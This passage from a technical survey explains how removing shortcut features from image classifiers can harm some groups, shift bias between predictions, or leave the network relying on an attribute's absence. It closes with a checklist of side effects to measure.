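| Both shortcuts agree | 6.53 | 5.14 | 3.58 |
| Only the background conflicts | 0.64 | −0.75 | 3.58 |
| Only the watermark conflicts | 3.76 | 5.14 | 0.81 |
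| Both conflict | −2.13 | −0.75 | 0.81 |

Randomising the watermark makes the model fail on pictures where only the background conflicts, because the watermark had helped the core feature outweigh the background in those pictures. The worst margin still improves, and Alavi proves that it always does in this model. Randomising the background first would have fixed every group, so it makes sense to start with the strongest shortcut.

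The weight on the background never changes here, unlike in Khani and Liang's example. A group can therefore lose accuracy even if the model does not rely more on any other shortcut. Deletion without retraining can cause the same kind of loss, because it also leaves the other weights unchanged.

Alavi tested the theory on bird photographs in which both the background and a watermark predicted the class. The background intervention lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% on pictures where only the watermark conflicted with the class. The watermark intervention lowered accuracy from 91.9% to 86.2% on pictures where only the background conflicted. Worst-group accuracy rose from 66.5% to 93.4% with the background intervention, 85.8% with the watermark intervention and 98.2% with both. The losses can be much larger when the core feature is hard to recognise. In a test with cats, dogs and eight artificial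 shortcuts, intervening on four of the shortcuts lowered accuracy by 42 points on groups where only the other four conflicted.

The same test showed that a common check, counting changed decisions, can miss shortcuts. With eight shortcuts, changing one rarely changes the decision, because the others outweigh it. The check found no shortcuts in three of five runs, whereas measuring the change in the score found all eight.

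Edits can also go wrong. An automatic editor may damage the bird while replacing the background, and the validator, a program that checks the edits, may fail to notice. The model then trains on a picture whose label no longer fits. In the simplified model, the share of such pictures has to stay below

(p − σ(R)) / (2p − 1)

where p is the reliability of the core feature, R is the total strength of the remaining shortcuts and σ(R) = 1/(1 + e^(−R)). In the example, the limit is 12.5% after the background intervention and 50% after both. Real networks were more fragile. With only the background covered, 5% of faulty edits cut worst-group accuracy on the birds from 93.4% to 63.4%. Alavi had predicted a limit of 10% for this case. A later correction for unequal class sizes gives 3%, which fits better, but Alavi derived it after seeing the result.

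Good edits are hard to produce. On UrbanCars, exact edits raised worst-group accuracy from 20.0% to 94.1%, while edits from generative models raised it to 72.0%. The generated edits seldom damaged the main object, but only 14% to 43% of those that passed the check had changed the background.

### Amplification that changes direction

A repair can also move bias from one prediction to another. Wang and Russakovsky trained a VGG16 network to predict both objects and gender on COCO, then repeated this with the people in the pictures partly or fully masked. The table gives their results in percentage points, with 95% intervals over five runs.

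| Pictures | Attribute-to-task | Task-to-attribute | 2017 measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.09 ± 0.17 | 2.67 ± 1.27 | 1.01 ± 0.40 |
| People partly masked | −0.42 ± 0.14 | 4.25 ± 0.89 | 1.41 ± 0.80 |
| People fully masked | −0.51 ± 0.19 | 4.91 ± 0.92 | 1.93 ± 0.55 |

With the people hidden, the network had less gender information that could affect its object predictions. But it still had to predict gender, so it relied more on the objects. The original attribute-to-task score was already close to zero, so masking removed little bias in that direction and nearly doubled the bias in the other. The 2017 measure shows that bias amplification increased, but not in which direction.

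The averages also hide large differences between objects. For keyboards, task-to-attribute amplification rose from 1.6 to 31.2 points, while for handbags it fell from 7.9 to 3.0.

For some tasks, the captioning model Equalizer reduced task-to-attribute amplification but increased attribute-to-task amplification. An ordinary model described one picture of a woman as a man selling bananas at a market. Equalizer correctly identified the woman but added a red dress and an umbrella that were not there. Wang and Russakovsky illustrate this with only a few captions, so the size of the effect is unclear. They suggest that some applications could write "person" instead of a gendered word.

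### Features that respond to absence

Networks can also use the fact that something is missing. *What is Missing?* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues, 2026) defines a unit as encoding the absence of a concept if adding the concept to the input lowers the unit's activation. Such encoding appears to be common in ImageNet networks. In VGG19, the pictures that activated each unit most produced an average activation of 2.98. Inserting a small patch chosen to suppress the unit cut this to 0.94, while a random patch cut it only to 2.68.

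They use photographs of skin lesions to show why this matters. Every benign lesion in their training data had a coloured patch next to it, and no malignant one did. A standard repair penalises the network during training if the patch contributes to the score for "benign". Their extended version also penalises any effect of the patch on the score for "malignant".

| Training | Patches on benign lesions | No patches | Patches on malignant lesions |
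|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 99% | 51% | 2% |
| Penalty on presence | 92% | 77% | 41% |
| Penalty on presence and absence | 89% | 81% | 59% |

After the standard repair, the network still treated a missing patch as a sign of cancer. When the link between patches and diagnosis was reversed, it recognised 88% of malignant lesions without a patch but only 17% of those with one. This failure is hard to see on pictures without patches, where the repair looks almost as good as training on unbiased data, which gave 81%. The extended penalty raised the 17% to 43%, so the network still relied on the patch, although Hesse and colleagues conclude that their strategy successfully removed the bias.

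Units of this kind are easy to miss when a person judges features by the examples that activate them most, as in SHIFT, because those examples do not contain the concept. Hesse and colleagues recommend also looking at the inputs that activate a unit least. If a unit is active only when the patch is missing, ablating it by setting its activation to zero has the same effect on later layers as adding a patch to every picture. Replacing its activation with the mean is less extreme.

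### A checklist

*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey, notes that the usual tests confirm only that a model avoids known shortcuts. Passing every check below therefore does not prove the model now uses the right features.

The checks compare the model before and after removal on the same test cases, over several training runs if the method involves retraining. A developer who edits test pictures should also make harmless edits of the same kind, such as replacing one forest with another, because any large edit can change the score. In Alavi's experiments, a test that compared edits only with minor pixel changes wrongly flagged 10 of 30 harmless edits.

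| Possible side effect | Measurement | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Some groups pay for the gains of others | Accuracy for every combination of class, protected attribute and known shortcut | A clear fall in any group, even if worst-group accuracy rises |
| The repair overcorrects | The gap between groups in predictions and in true labels | A predicted gap well below the true one |
| Another shortcut gains weight | Change in score when that shortcut alone is altered | A larger change than before removal |
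| A group loses the support of a helpful shortcut | Accuracy when the other shortcuts conflict with the class, one at a time and together | A fall in accuracy with no increase in reliance on any shortcut |
| Bias moves to another prediction | Attribute-to-task and task-to-attribute amplification, for each pair | One score falls and the other rises |
| The model uses the absence of the removed attribute | Accuracy on shifted data, with the attribute missing and with its link to the class reversed | Good results when it is missing, poor ones when the link is reversed |
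| Edited training pictures have the wrong labels | A manual check of a random sample of edits | Damaged objects, or shortcuts that the edits left unchanged |
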